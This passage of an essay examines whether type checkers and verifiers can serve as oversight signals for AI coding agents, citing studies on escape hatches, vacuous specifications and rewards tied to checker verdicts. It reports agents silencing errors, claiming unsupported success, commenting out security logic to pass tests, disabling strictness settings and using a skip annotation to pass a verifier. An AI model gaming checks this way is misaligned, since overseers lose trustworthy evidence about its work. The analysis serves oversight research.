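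An agent might write an escape hatch for at least three reasons, and the same line can result from each. Take this one, from a program that handles items in a shop:

```typescript
const price = (item as any).price;
```

The agent may have needed the assertion because the library's declaration file omits a `price` field that really exists, and the checker would otherwise reject correct code. Or the agent may have been imitating its training data, which contains a lot of TypeScript written this way. In that case the declaration may well include `price`, and the assertion is unnecessary. The third possibility is that the field is actually called `unitPrice`, and the agent used the assertion to silence the checker's error. The program then reads a field that doesn't exist, and the customer's total comes out as NaN.

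A reviewer can delete the assertion and run the checker again. If the checker still accepts the line, the assertion was unnecessary, which suggests the agent added it by imitation. If the checker reports an error, the reviewer has to find out whether items really have a `price`. An error doesn't fully establish why the agent added the assertion, since an agent that adds assertions out of habit can hide a real error by accident.

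Pohle's labelled suppressions are good evidence of genuine need, at least in old code that the agent isn't allowed to change. The evidence for imitation is indirect. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025), described agents that wrote types as they went along, got the program running and only then ran the checker. An `any` written before the checker ran can't be a response to one of its error messages. Kiro's figures are similar evidence for newer models, which called the checking tool in only 2.74% to 22.26% of conversations, depending on the model. Some may have run a compiler from the command line instead, which these figures would not include.

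Agents do silence errors. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. They found that agents that could not complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success without support, when they should have stopped. In one case, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic. But the reports come from users who noticed a problem, so they can't show how often this happens, and most of the failures had nothing to do with types. Ronacher saw a milder version with complicated library types, where the agent tried repeated manipulations and none helped.

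Lee and colleagues hypothesized that agents use the type system to get around checks instead of solving the underlying problem, and conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over type soundness. Their data are equally consistent with agents simply imitating existing code, because a pull request contains only the finished code. Researchers would need the agents' session logs to distinguish the two explanations, since those logs record whether a type error occurred before the agent wrote `any`.

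## When a type checker is independent of the author it checks

An agent that can run the type checker, edit its code and run the checker again will usually finish with code that passes. How much a reviewer can learn from that depends on how much influence the agent had over the check. An auditor may follow fixed accounting rules, but the audit is worth little if the company chose which accounts to open. For a type checker, independence has four conditions:

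- Fixed rules: written rules determine the verdict, with no trained model involved.
- Protected settings: the author cannot alter the checker or its configuration.
- An outside specification: someone other than the author chooses the property that the checker tests.
- No optimisation against the verdict: nobody has trained the author, or selected its output, to make the checker accept.

### Fixed rules and protected settings

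The TypeScript compiler meets the condition of fixed rules, but a model reviewer does not, even when it applies a written rule. For example, if a company asks a model to enforce a rule that no function may return a missing price, the verdict still depends on the model's training.

Settings are easier to overlook. This function removes spaces from a coupon code, which may be missing:

```typescript
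function label(coupon: string | undefined): string {
  return coupon.trim();
}
```

The checker rejects the function only if the setting `strictNullChecks` is on. If it is off, the checker accepts the function, and the program stops when a customer has no coupon. The setting is one line in `tsconfig.json`, which normally sits in the project beside the code, so an agent that can edit the project can turn it off. The checker then no longer reports errors of this kind in any file.

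A team can protect the settings by running the deciding check on a server that takes its configuration and compiler from somewhere the agent can't write to. The agent can still run its own check while it works, but that result doesn't determine whether the code is accepted. Suppression comments remain a weakness because they act as settings the author writes inside the code.

### Who writes the types

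A type checker compares code with types, so its verdict is only as independent as the types are. Suppose the shop takes card payments through an outside provider and needs a function that writes receipts. A programmer who knows that banks decline some payments writes the types and the function's first line, and leaves the rest to a model:

```typescript
type Payment =
  | { status: "paid"; amount: number }
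  | { status: "declined" };

function receipt(p: Payment): string {
  // the model writes this part
}
```

The type allows two kinds of payment, and only a paid one has an amount. A model that forgets about declined payments might write this body:

```typescript
return "Paid " + p.amount;   // rejected
```

The checker rejects it because `p` may be a declined payment, which has no `amount`. To get the code accepted without an escape hatch, the model has to deal with the missing case:

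```typescript
if (p.status === "paid") return "Paid " + p.amount;
return "Payment declined";   // accepted
```

The programmer knew something that the model had overlooked, and the type brought that knowledge into the check. Now let the model write everything:

```typescript
type Payment = { status: string; amount: number };

function receipt(p: Payment): string {
  return "Paid " + p.amount;   // accepted
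}
```

This is the same body that the checker rejected before. When the provider reports a declined payment, the customer gets a receipt that reads "Paid undefined". Acceptance shows only that the body agrees with the type, and both came from the same mistaken idea of what a payment is. The model didn't have to weaken an annotation to get the body accepted, although an author who controls the annotations can do that too. The function contains no `any`, cast or suppression comment, so a search for escape hatches would find nothing. Even a sound type system would accept it. A run-time check on the provider's message would catch the missing amount, but TypeScript doesn't add one.

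A specification written by an outsider can still be weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) gives a test for specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that programs meet stated conditions. A specification is weak if two programs that satisfy it return different outputs for the same valid input. The programmer's version of `receipt` is weak by that test, since a body that always returned an empty string would pass the type checker. Nearly all ordinary types are weak too, though `for all a, a → a` is an exception. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that most research judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it, which can't reveal whether wrong programs would also satisfy it.

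*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote both the code and a specification much stronger than a type. A team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 read a description of each problem, wrote a Dafny specification, a program and a proof, then translated the result into Rust. Of the 1,080 solutions that the verifier accepted in full on one set of problems, 124 (11.5%) failed tests that the agents had not seen. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of the failures may come from the translation or from faulty tests, so these figures are only a rough measure of bad specifications.

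Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. For the list [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. Specifications were often inadequate even when the program worked. On the harder set, 1,316 solutions verified and passed their tests, but only 535 of them passed further checks, which included whether the specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

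They also reproduced an earlier system and ran it on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their result, so the verifier proved nothing about their answers. Most of the programs did work, but the evidence for that came from the basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed. A headline figure of 99.1% verified would have wrongly implied that the verifier had shown it.

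A different danger appears when a model writes a specification for existing code that is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave three models each program and its task description, without mentioning that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification. A good specification should make verification fail. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both well-formed and faithful to the task.

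The verifier accepted an incorrect program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or 6.8%. In 74 of these cases, Wang and colleagues classified the specification as too weak to expose the mistake. In the other 111, the model had copied the mistake from the faulty code into the specification. With the same kind of input, the verifier accepted only 18.5% of correct programs, so it was about 2.7 times as likely to accept a correct program as an incorrect one. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, it was about seven times as likely. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence of correctness, but far weaker than the word "verified" suggests. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have made them worse at the task.

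One of their examples shows why a model might copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus that grows by one layer at a time, and the program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it used the same formula as the specification, and the verifier proved the match at once. When it also saw the task, it defined the count layer by layer:

c(1) = 1, and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

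The two definitions agree, but verification failed because the verifier couldn't prove this automatically. An agent can get its code accepted faster by taking the specification from the code rather than from the task.

The obvious remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the specification. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for a software layer that carries out an AI agent's requests, such as reading a file or using a tool. A model writes the rules for the layer before seeing the layer's code, and later steps cannot weaken them. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the process with the code visible. One of the two programs they tested didn't fit the template for the rules. The model that could see the code left one of the template's records empty. A rule that every recorded action must be permitted holds automatically when the record is empty, and the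 specification passed the verifier and all three of the project's quality checks. The model that couldn't see the code fitted the program's actions into the template, so the rule had something to restrict. Two programs are too few to show how often this happens.

Hiding the code doesn't help if two models misinterpret the request in the same way. A second model told only to describe a card payment may also omit declined payments. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the intent gap. One remedy Lahiri surveys is showing the user small tests that distinguish the likely readings of a request. Reading the types is another safeguard that takes little effort. The model's version of `Payment` is one line long, and anyone who has dealt with card payments could spot what is missing. In an existing project, people have usually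 written many of the types already, so a reviewer can start with the ones the agent added or changed.

### Training against the verdict

Developers and agents can optimise against a checker's verdict in several ways. A developer can use the checker's result as the score in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A team can generate twenty versions of a function and keep one that passes. An agent can keep editing its code within a single session until the errors stop. A program meets the condition if its author had no access to the checker, was not trained on its results, and submitted only once.

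Suppose a model writes 100 faulty programs, and the type checker catches the 60 that contain a type error. If training teaches the model to avoid type errors by understanding its tasks better, those 60 become correct programs. If it only learns to make the types match, all 100 are still faulty and the checker catches none. The checker's verdict is accurate in both cases, because the accepted programs contain no type errors, but in the second case it no longer helps anyone tell good programs from bad ones. Models have sometimes learned to raise an automatic score for code without doing the task.

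In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared a static-checking reward with four others. They trained DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, two models that are small by current standards and that produce a program by filling in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The static-checking reward was the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for untidy style and likely mistakes in Python, such as undefined names. Pylint is not a type checker, so the results apply to type checking only by analogy.

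The other rewards were for passing tests, for producing an answer from which a script could extract some code, for code that follows Python's grammar, and for similarity to a reference solution. After training on hard problems, each model attempted every evaluation problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three attempts passed the tests. The figures are percentages of problems solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set:

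| Reward in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Extractable code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Valid grammar | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to a solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the most reliable of the rewards that don't require running the code. It was also 9.4% faster per training step than running tests. On MBPP, a third set of problems, the choice between the two made little difference. DiffuCoder scored 61.7% with static checking and 60.8% with the test reward, and Dream-Coder scored 61.8% and 61.9%.

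DiffuCoder scored 67.1% on HumanEval when trained on checker scores and 53.9% when trained on the test reward, but most of that gain can't be due to what Pylint found. A reward for extractable code reached 65.2%, three problems fewer, though it carries almost no information about whether a program is right. The tables don't include scores for the models before this training, so the test reward may have made DiffuCoder worse. Each result also comes from a single training run.

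Adding more components to the combined reward raised the total, but mainly through the parts that were easy to satisfy, while success on the tests stayed low. DiffuCoder's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 14.9% with the test reward alone to between 8.4% and 10.8% with the combinations. Dream-Coder improved under most combinations, from 3.6% to as much as 11.1%. Training on the Pylint score alone sometimes gave better results than training on tests, but the study doesn't show that higher checker scores lead to more correct code.

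Duncan asserts that language models have already learned to treat a passing TypeScript check as the goal, but offers no data on their training. A team that uses a commercial model usually can't find out whether its training included type checking. It is safer to assume it did, especially since the agent will probably run the checker repeatedly during the task.

### The argument for the checker as an oversight signal

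*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a general case for relying on a verifier instead of on the AI system it checks. In its proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the system was built. One example is an AI model that translates C programs into Rust, with a proof that the old and new programs behave alike.

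An oversight signal is evidence that people use to decide whether to accept an AI system's work. For a type checker, the argument has four premises:

1. Checking a program against a specification doesn't require trust in the program's author.
2. People need to understand only the specification and the checker.
3. The specification covers something that people care about.
4. A more capable author still can't get a program accepted if it violates the specification.

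If all four hold, people can use the verdict to oversee an author whose work they don't read and whose aims they can't inspect.

The premise about trust fails if the agent can change the settings or the types, so the agent must not be able to change either. Moon and Varshney take this further with a proof that treats the AI model as a function with no body that may return any action. The verifier has to show that the surrounding software never carries out a forbidden one. The trusted base excludes the model but still includes the written policy, the verifier and the assumption that the agent has no other route to the outside world.

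In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people need to understand very little. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so an AI system can find the proof, and the proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The checkers for TypeScript and Python are far larger, and even dedicated provers have accepted false proofs. The specification can be long too. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Ordinary types specify much less, so people can read them, but they give a weaker guarantee.

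Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly attacked the idea that a specification can cover what people care about. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but that guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing.

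In response to that essay, a reader pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Type checking is narrower still. A type such as `number[]` describes values inside a program, so checking it requires no model of the outside world. But the accuracy of `Payment` depends on what messages the provider sends. The critics' objection therefore applies to type checkers mainly where data enters a program from outside.

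The claim about capable authors is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when a powerful system is optimising for it. Soundness is a good partial answer, because the soundness theorem covers every program the checker accepts, including one by an extremely capable author looking for loopholes. Such an author can exploit only what the types leave out or flaws in the trusted base. With TypeScript, the author can also look for accepted programs that violate their own types. The argument is therefore strongest for a sound checker with protected settings and types that people have written or reviewed.

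### Combining checkers, reviewers and tests

Type checkers, tests and model reviewers tend to miss different things:

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | All inputs, for a narrow class of errors | Wrong results of the right type, and mistakes in the types |
| Tests | The program's actual results, on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody chose, and mistakes in the expected results |
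| Model reviewer | Anything it can infer from the code and the request | Errors in plausible code, and misreadings it shares with the author |

The benefit of a second check depends on how often it fails on the programs that got past the first. For two checks A and B applied to faulty programs:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose the tests miss 20% of faulty programs and the type checker misses 40%. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of faulty programs get past both. If every faulty program that gets past the tests also gets past the type checker, the pair misses 20% and the checker adds nothing. If they never miss the same program, the pair misses none. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply independent failure rates in this way to explain why redundant components, such as different kinds of sensor in a self-driving car, can be much safer together.

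The figure falls when the type checker and the tests catch different kinds of errors. A test can catch the version of `total` that starts from 1, which the type checker accepts, and the type checker can catch a misspelt field in a branch that no test runs. The figure rises when the code, types and tests have the same author. An agent that has forgotten about declined payments will probably write tests only for paid ones, so the type check and the tests will both pass, even though they use different methods.

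*The Specification Spectrum* describes the same problem when a developer and a model both forget an edge case, and recommends property-based testing, which tries thousands of random inputs. That would help with an empty list, but not with the receipts if the test generator followed the agent's `Payment` type, because every generated payment would have an amount.

A model reviewer might notice the missing case by comparing the function with the provider's documentation. Wang and colleagues found that HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in ordinary language about a program's state, was better at predicting whether code met its requirements than their model-written formal specifications were. A fixed-rule check can thus be less informative than a model's opinion when a model also wrote the specification. But a reviewer built on the same model as the author may repeat the author's misreading,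 and neither a confident tone nor a second run would reveal it.

Requiring every check to pass also rejects more correct programs, even when the added checks catch more faults. Alternatively, one check can be used to test another. *ATLAS* (2025), an automated system for producing verified Dafny programs, uses test cases to filter out degenerate specifications. For the receipts, one recorded message about a real declined payment would be enough to test the agent's type. The message has no `amount`, so it doesn't match the type, and as a test input it produces "Paid undefined". It comes from the provider, so it doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions about payments.

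## How well passing the type checker predicts working code

Suppose an agent misspells a field name in the shop's checkout code, runs the type checker, reads the error message and corrects the spelling. The checker has helped the agent finish its task, but the shop's owner, who sees only that the final version passed, still has to decide how far to trust it. Helping agents and informing overseers are separate benefits that need different evidence, though arguments for type checking often treat them as one. Researchers can test whether a checker helps agents by comparing how many tasks they solve with and without it, but to test whether its result helps an overseer, they have to compare how often accepted and rejected programs turn out to be faulty.

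### Checking types while the model writes

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues found that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript programs from six open models were type errors, which is the figure GitHub cited. They then tried to prevent such errors with type-constrained decoding, which checks types as the model writes.

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short run of characters. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the decoder draws one. Type-constrained decoding adds a test after each draw. The decoder keeps the token only if the partial program s, including that token, meets this condition:

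there is some text s′ such that s followed by s′ is a well-typed program

Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero and samples again. An ordinary type checker can't run this test because it checks only complete programs and reports an error for any unfinished one.

Mündler and colleagues test the condition with a prefix automaton. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. In theirs, each state records which part of the program the model is writing, such as the argument of a function call, and the variables declared so far with their types. In a prefix automaton, every reachable state has some route to a finished program. The decoder rejects any token that leads to no state.

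In one example, the model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text represents a whole number:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects text, but `num` is already a number. CodeLlama 34B, one of the six models, continued with `, 10)`, which the compiler rejects. A decoder that enforced only TypeScript's grammar would have allowed it:

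| Next characters | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejects | Rejects | The call still needs its closing bracket |
| `ber` | Allows | Rejects | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | Allows | Rejects | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Rejects | `parseInt` needs text |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | The result is text |

To check whether an expression that starts with `num` can still become a string, the decoder searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. Reading the member `toString` leads from `number` to the type of a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`, the goal type. The decoder therefore allows `.toString()`, and with that continuation CodeLlama completed the program correctly.

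The search could go on forever because some operations produce ever more complicated function types, so Mündler and colleagues made it skip types more complicated than the goal requires. The decoder therefore forbids some code that TypeScript would accept, but any program the model finishes under the constraint is well-typed.

### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more working programs

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval and MBPP, the sets of short programming problems from the previous section. The models wrote functions from descriptions or translated them from Python. Compilation errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model with a 60% pass rate would rise to about 62% or 63%.

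The figures for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, help explain the gap. It made 636 attempts at the HumanEval functions. Without the constraint, about 451 of them failed, but about 348 of those had compiled, so preventing type errors could not have fixed them. The constraint cut the number of non-compiling programs from 103 to 44. Only about seven of the 59 extra programs that compiled also passed their tests, so the others evidently had faults besides the type errors.

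Stronger models gained more from each prevented error. With Qwen2.5 32B, 15 of the 21 extra programs that compiled across both problem sets also worked. If a model chooses the right method but makes a small mistake, preventing the type error is enough to make the program work, whereas a program built on the wrong method will compile and still fail.

Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to attempts that had failed to compile without it, to imitate a decoder that covers all of TypeScript. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied it to every attempt by the same six models. In nearly all settings, the models solved fewer problems with the constraint than without it. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, fell from 81.5% to 74.7% on HumanEval at the most random setting. The decoder doesn't support some ordinary TypeScript, such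 as calling a function defined later in the file. When it blocked such code, the model had to continue with text it had rated as improbable, and it often kept generating until it reached the time or length limit. A complete constraint on syntax did help, so Biagiola and colleagues attribute the worse results to gaps in the type constraint, not to constrained generation itself.

In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) checked a model's code at the end of each statement, block or function, and sent the model back to an earlier point when a check failed. They had Qwen3-4B, another small model, translate 300 C programs into Rust. With these checks, 246 translations compiled, compared with 217 from a model that repaired its finished translations using error messages. The checked translations matched the original program on every test input in 25 cases, compared with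 28 for the repaired ones, a difference well within chance.

The six models in the type-constrained experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and have 2 to 34 billion parameters, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The method also requires the probability of every token, which commercial services did not supply when Mündler and colleagues published.

The constraint also leaves ways to bypass type checking. Its core rules come from the safe part of TypeScript that Bierman and colleagues defined, but the working version adds type assertions, with `"hello" as any` as the example in its list of supported features. Mündler and colleagues excluded six MBPP problems whose supplied types used `any`, but a model under the constraint could still write `any` itself. "Well-typed" here therefore means only that the compiler accepts the program.

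### Whether agents finish more tasks

GitHub declared in an article that typed languages win the old debate with untyped ones because types catch the sort of surprises that AI-written code introduces. It cited the 94% figure and the growth of typed languages as evidence, but neither measures how many tasks agents completed.

*Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (Nazarova, 2026) reports Evil Martians' analysis of public benchmarks, which use real problems from software projects in ten languages. Evil Martians is a software consultancy that built the official coding-agent benchmark for the web framework Ruby on Rails. At the same level of difficulty, agents solved about 65% of tasks in both the typed and the dynamic languages, and 67% in Python. Agents did no better in TypeScript than in JavaScript on any of three benchmarks, once the company had corrected the benchmarks'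 language labels.

One reason may be that the agents ran the TypeScript compiler in only about a tenth of the TypeScript runs. The company therefore set up another 104 runs on a single Rails application, using plain Ruby, Ruby with Sorbet, and Ruby with RBS, which is Ruby's own notation for type signatures. The agents checked types when told to. They solved 57% to 61% of the tasks with the type tools and 58% without. When they had the tools, they spent 20% to 28% of their time on them.

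Evil Martians sells work in Ruby, a dynamic language, so the result suits its business, though it has published every run and script. The Rails test is also small: if the runs were split about equally among the three versions, each had roughly 35, and chance could easily move a solve rate by eight percentage points. The test can rule out a large benefit on that application but not a modest one.

Nazarova found only one earlier head-to-head test. Yusuke Endoh, one of Ruby's core developers, had Claude Code build a small version of Git 600 times across 15 language setups. The statically typed languages were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. Endoh warned that the task was small and that static typing should matter more at larger scales.

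*Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a report from Meta's Python type checker project, Pyrefly, found a modest benefit. On well-typed code, feedback from a type checker raised an agent's success rate from about 80% to 84% and reduced the number of steps it took. On code with few annotations, the feedback made no meaningful difference, and agents sometimes left their task to fix type errors in neighbouring code. Agents did best with a result after every edit, and never went back to fix anything when the check ran only at the end.

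The Pyrefly team, which has the opposite interest to Evil Martians, compared well-typed and poorly typed code using different tasks, models and checkers. For well-typed code, it used an internal Meta benchmark with Claude Opus and an older checker, Pyre. For poorly typed code, it used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3. The difference in benefit could therefore come from any of these changes as well as from the annotations.

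Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, ran a more controlled test in Shplait, a teaching language without escape hatches such as `any`. They planted one type error in each of 60 programs and asked an agent to repair it, varying only the feedback:

| Feedback to the agent | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, with type checking off | 33.5% | 92.8% |
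| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| The types and the place where they conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% |
| All the expressions involved in the conflict | 52.8% | 95.7% |

Type errors helped the weaker model a good deal and the stronger one by three points at most, partly because the stronger model could already repair nearly everything. Haiku did worse when Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless letters. It then repaired 62.8% of the programs from test results alone, 54.0% from the two conflicting types, and 69.7% from the fullest message. At least in that version, a type error that gave just the two conflicting types was less useful than a failed test.

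A case study of one company's code found a similar pattern. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the share of commits (saved sets of changes) that were fixes, as a rough sign of how often earlier work had gone wrong. With Claude Opus, the share was 41.7% for TypeScript and 48.4% for Python, a gap that could be due to chance because there were only 143 commits. With a weaker model running on the company's own machines, the shares were 63.3% and 86.8%. The TypeScript and Python files did different jobs, so types may not explain the whole difference, but a weaker model does make more of the mistakes that a compiler can catch.

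On this evidence, a type checker gives a capable agent a small advantage at best on ordinary tasks, and a weak agent a larger one. But solve rates don't measure how much of the incorrect code a type checker rejects. If agents solve 58% of tasks with or without type checking, a checker that rejected most of the failed attempts at the other 42% would still be very valuable to whoever has to accept the work.

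### Which faults get past the checker

An overseer needs to know what goes wrong in code that has passed the type checker. In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) sorted 633 bugs from 16 open-source TypeScript projects by kind. People labelled a sample, and a small model labelled the rest, with human spot checks. The largest group was 172 bugs involving build tools and configuration, though 72 of these came from just two projects. Another 88 came from misusing a library or other interface, and 59 were logic errors.

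Type errors still accounted for 75 bugs, or about 12%, in projects written mainly in TypeScript, which checks types. Tang and colleagues attribute many of them to unsafe casts, missing annotations and `any`. An older study of JavaScript put type-related bugs at about 33%, so TypeScript may well have prevented some. However, the two studies used different categories and projects, and the newer one didn't separate code written by people from code written by agents.

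These figures cover only the bugs that remained, so they can't show how many the checker had already stopped. The usual reference for that is a 2017 study by Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr, which estimated that static typing could have prevented about 15% of JavaScript bugs. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Justus Bogner and Manuel Merkel. Like the 2017 study, it predates coding agents, and it found that TypeScript projects had better code quality than JavaScript projects but not significantly fewer bugs.

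There doesn't seem to be a direct count of faults in agent-written TypeScript that passed the type checker. The nearest figures come from other kinds of model-written code. *CodeTD* (2026) attributes about 78% of incorrect programs to logical errors, where the program runs but does not do what the request specified, and concludes that static analysis does little to find them.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 6,020 results. Of these, 76.41% passed, 8.65% failed to compile or build, and 12.39% compiled and ran to the end but controlled the equipment wrongly. Most of the rest failed before reaching the compiler. In a real plant, the 12.39% would be the dangerous group, because nothing in the build would distinguish them from working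 programs.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives examples of such faults in ordinary software. In one, a program should grant a permission for a single session but records it with the value `"allow_always"`. In another, any unexpected failure makes a function return `"deny"`, so the calling code can't distinguish the failure from a refusal. Every value has the right type, and a reader who doesn't know the intended policy could easily miss either fault.

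### How far acceptance should raise confidence

The value of an acceptance depends on how many programs were correct beforehand and how many faulty ones the checker rejects. Take some invented rates. An agent writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 are correct. The checker accepts 98% of the correct programs and rejects 30% of the faulty ones. It therefore accepts 686 correct programs and 210 faulty ones, so the chance that an accepted program is correct is:

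686 / (686 + 210) ≈ 77%

Passing the type checker raises the probability that a program works from 70% to 77%. Rejection is much stronger evidence, since 90 of the 104 programs the checker rejects (87%) are faulty.

An overseer rarely sees those rejections, because the agent has usually run the checker and changed the code before submitting it. All 1,000 submissions then pass. Up to 790 of them may be correct if the agent repaired the 90 faulty programs, but only 700 if it silenced the errors.

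The same calculation is possible with published results, if "working" means passing the tests in each experiment:

| Programs | Working, of all | Working, of those that compiled | Share of faulty programs that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, short TypeScript functions (Mündler and colleagues) | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, the same functions (Mündler and colleagues) | 80% | 82% | 13% |
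| Qwen3-4B, C to Rust, after repair attempts (Zhou and colleagues) | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| Five models, controller programs (*Compilation Is Not Correctness*) | 78% | 86% | 41% |

Compiling raised the chance that a program worked by two to eight percentage points. The chance also depended on which model wrote the program. Both TypeScript models were tested on the same problems with the same compiler, but an accepted program from one was more than twice as likely to work as one from the other. A team therefore learns more from knowing how often an agent's code works than from seeing one program pass the type checker.

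A compiler also reports errors other than type errors, so type checking alone would do slightly worse. Tests can also be too lenient. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

The rate was much higher in the Shplait experiment, where 97.9% of the Qwen2.5-Coder repairs that passed the type checker (854 of 872) also passed every test. Krishnamurthi and Flatt warn that this may reflect how they built the programs. Each program was correct apart from a single planted type error, so removing the error usually made it work again. The agent also saw the test results after its code passed the checker and could then try again.

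The count may also be incomplete. It includes 18 failures, the same as the number of runs that timed out with tests still failing. Hundreds of other runs stopped because the agent had used up its retries, and if some of those ended with well-typed code that failed its tests, the true rate is lower. The result is still good evidence for the narrow case of an agent repairing a working program that someone broke with one type error.

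If an agent always submits code that compiles, the type checker's verdict can't distinguish its good work from its bad. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes agents that repaired violations of projects' design rules in several languages. In Java, TypeScript and Python, every repair compiled. The ones that still failed were in Python, where a rule restricted which parts of a program could depend on which others. The agents deleted the offending behaviour when they should have moved it to another part of the program.

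## Forbidding the escape hatches in agent-written code

A checked subset is a version of a language without the escape hatches. An agent restricted to one can't get rejected code accepted by writing `any` or a suppression comment. Most languages offer restrictions that close only some escape hatches, and the ones left open are often in libraries.

A single escape hatch can let unverified code pass a verifier. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) asked open models to write programs for Stainless, a verifier that tries to prove properties of Scala code. None of the models could reliably write code that compiled. In one program that did compile, which computed factorials, the model had marked functions with `@library`, an annotation meant for code already verified elsewhere. Stainless skipped those functions, so the program passed although nothing had been proved about them.

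### Compiler settings and lint rules

TypeScript's `strict` setting turns on a group of checks, including the `noImplicitAny` and `strictNullChecks` of earlier sections. A programmer can still write `any` openly.

A linter, a program that searches source code for patterns a team has banned, can go further. In typescript-eslint, the usual set of lint rules for TypeScript, `no-explicit-any` reports the written word. Other rules use the checker's own types to find values that have the type `any` without the word appearing. They report both lines of the earlier function that loaded a shop's order:

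```typescript
const data = JSON.parse(text);   // unsafe assignment
return data.order;               // unsafe member access, unsafe return
```

Further lint rules ban type assertions, the non-null assertion operator (`!`) and comments that suppress type errors. But an `eslint-disable` comment can turn these rules off, so the team also has to configure the linter to ignore such comments and keep that setting where the agent can't edit it.

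Some unsound code still passes these rules. They don't flag the earlier example that put text into a list of numbers by giving the list a second name, because it used no `any`, assertion or comment. They also miss false library declarations, such as the one for `fetchPrices`, because the declared type is an ordinary list of numbers.

### Testing data from outside

Once a team has banned `any`, an agent needs another type for data whose shape it doesn't know. TypeScript's `unknown` serves this purpose, because the program has to test such a value before using it:

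```typescript
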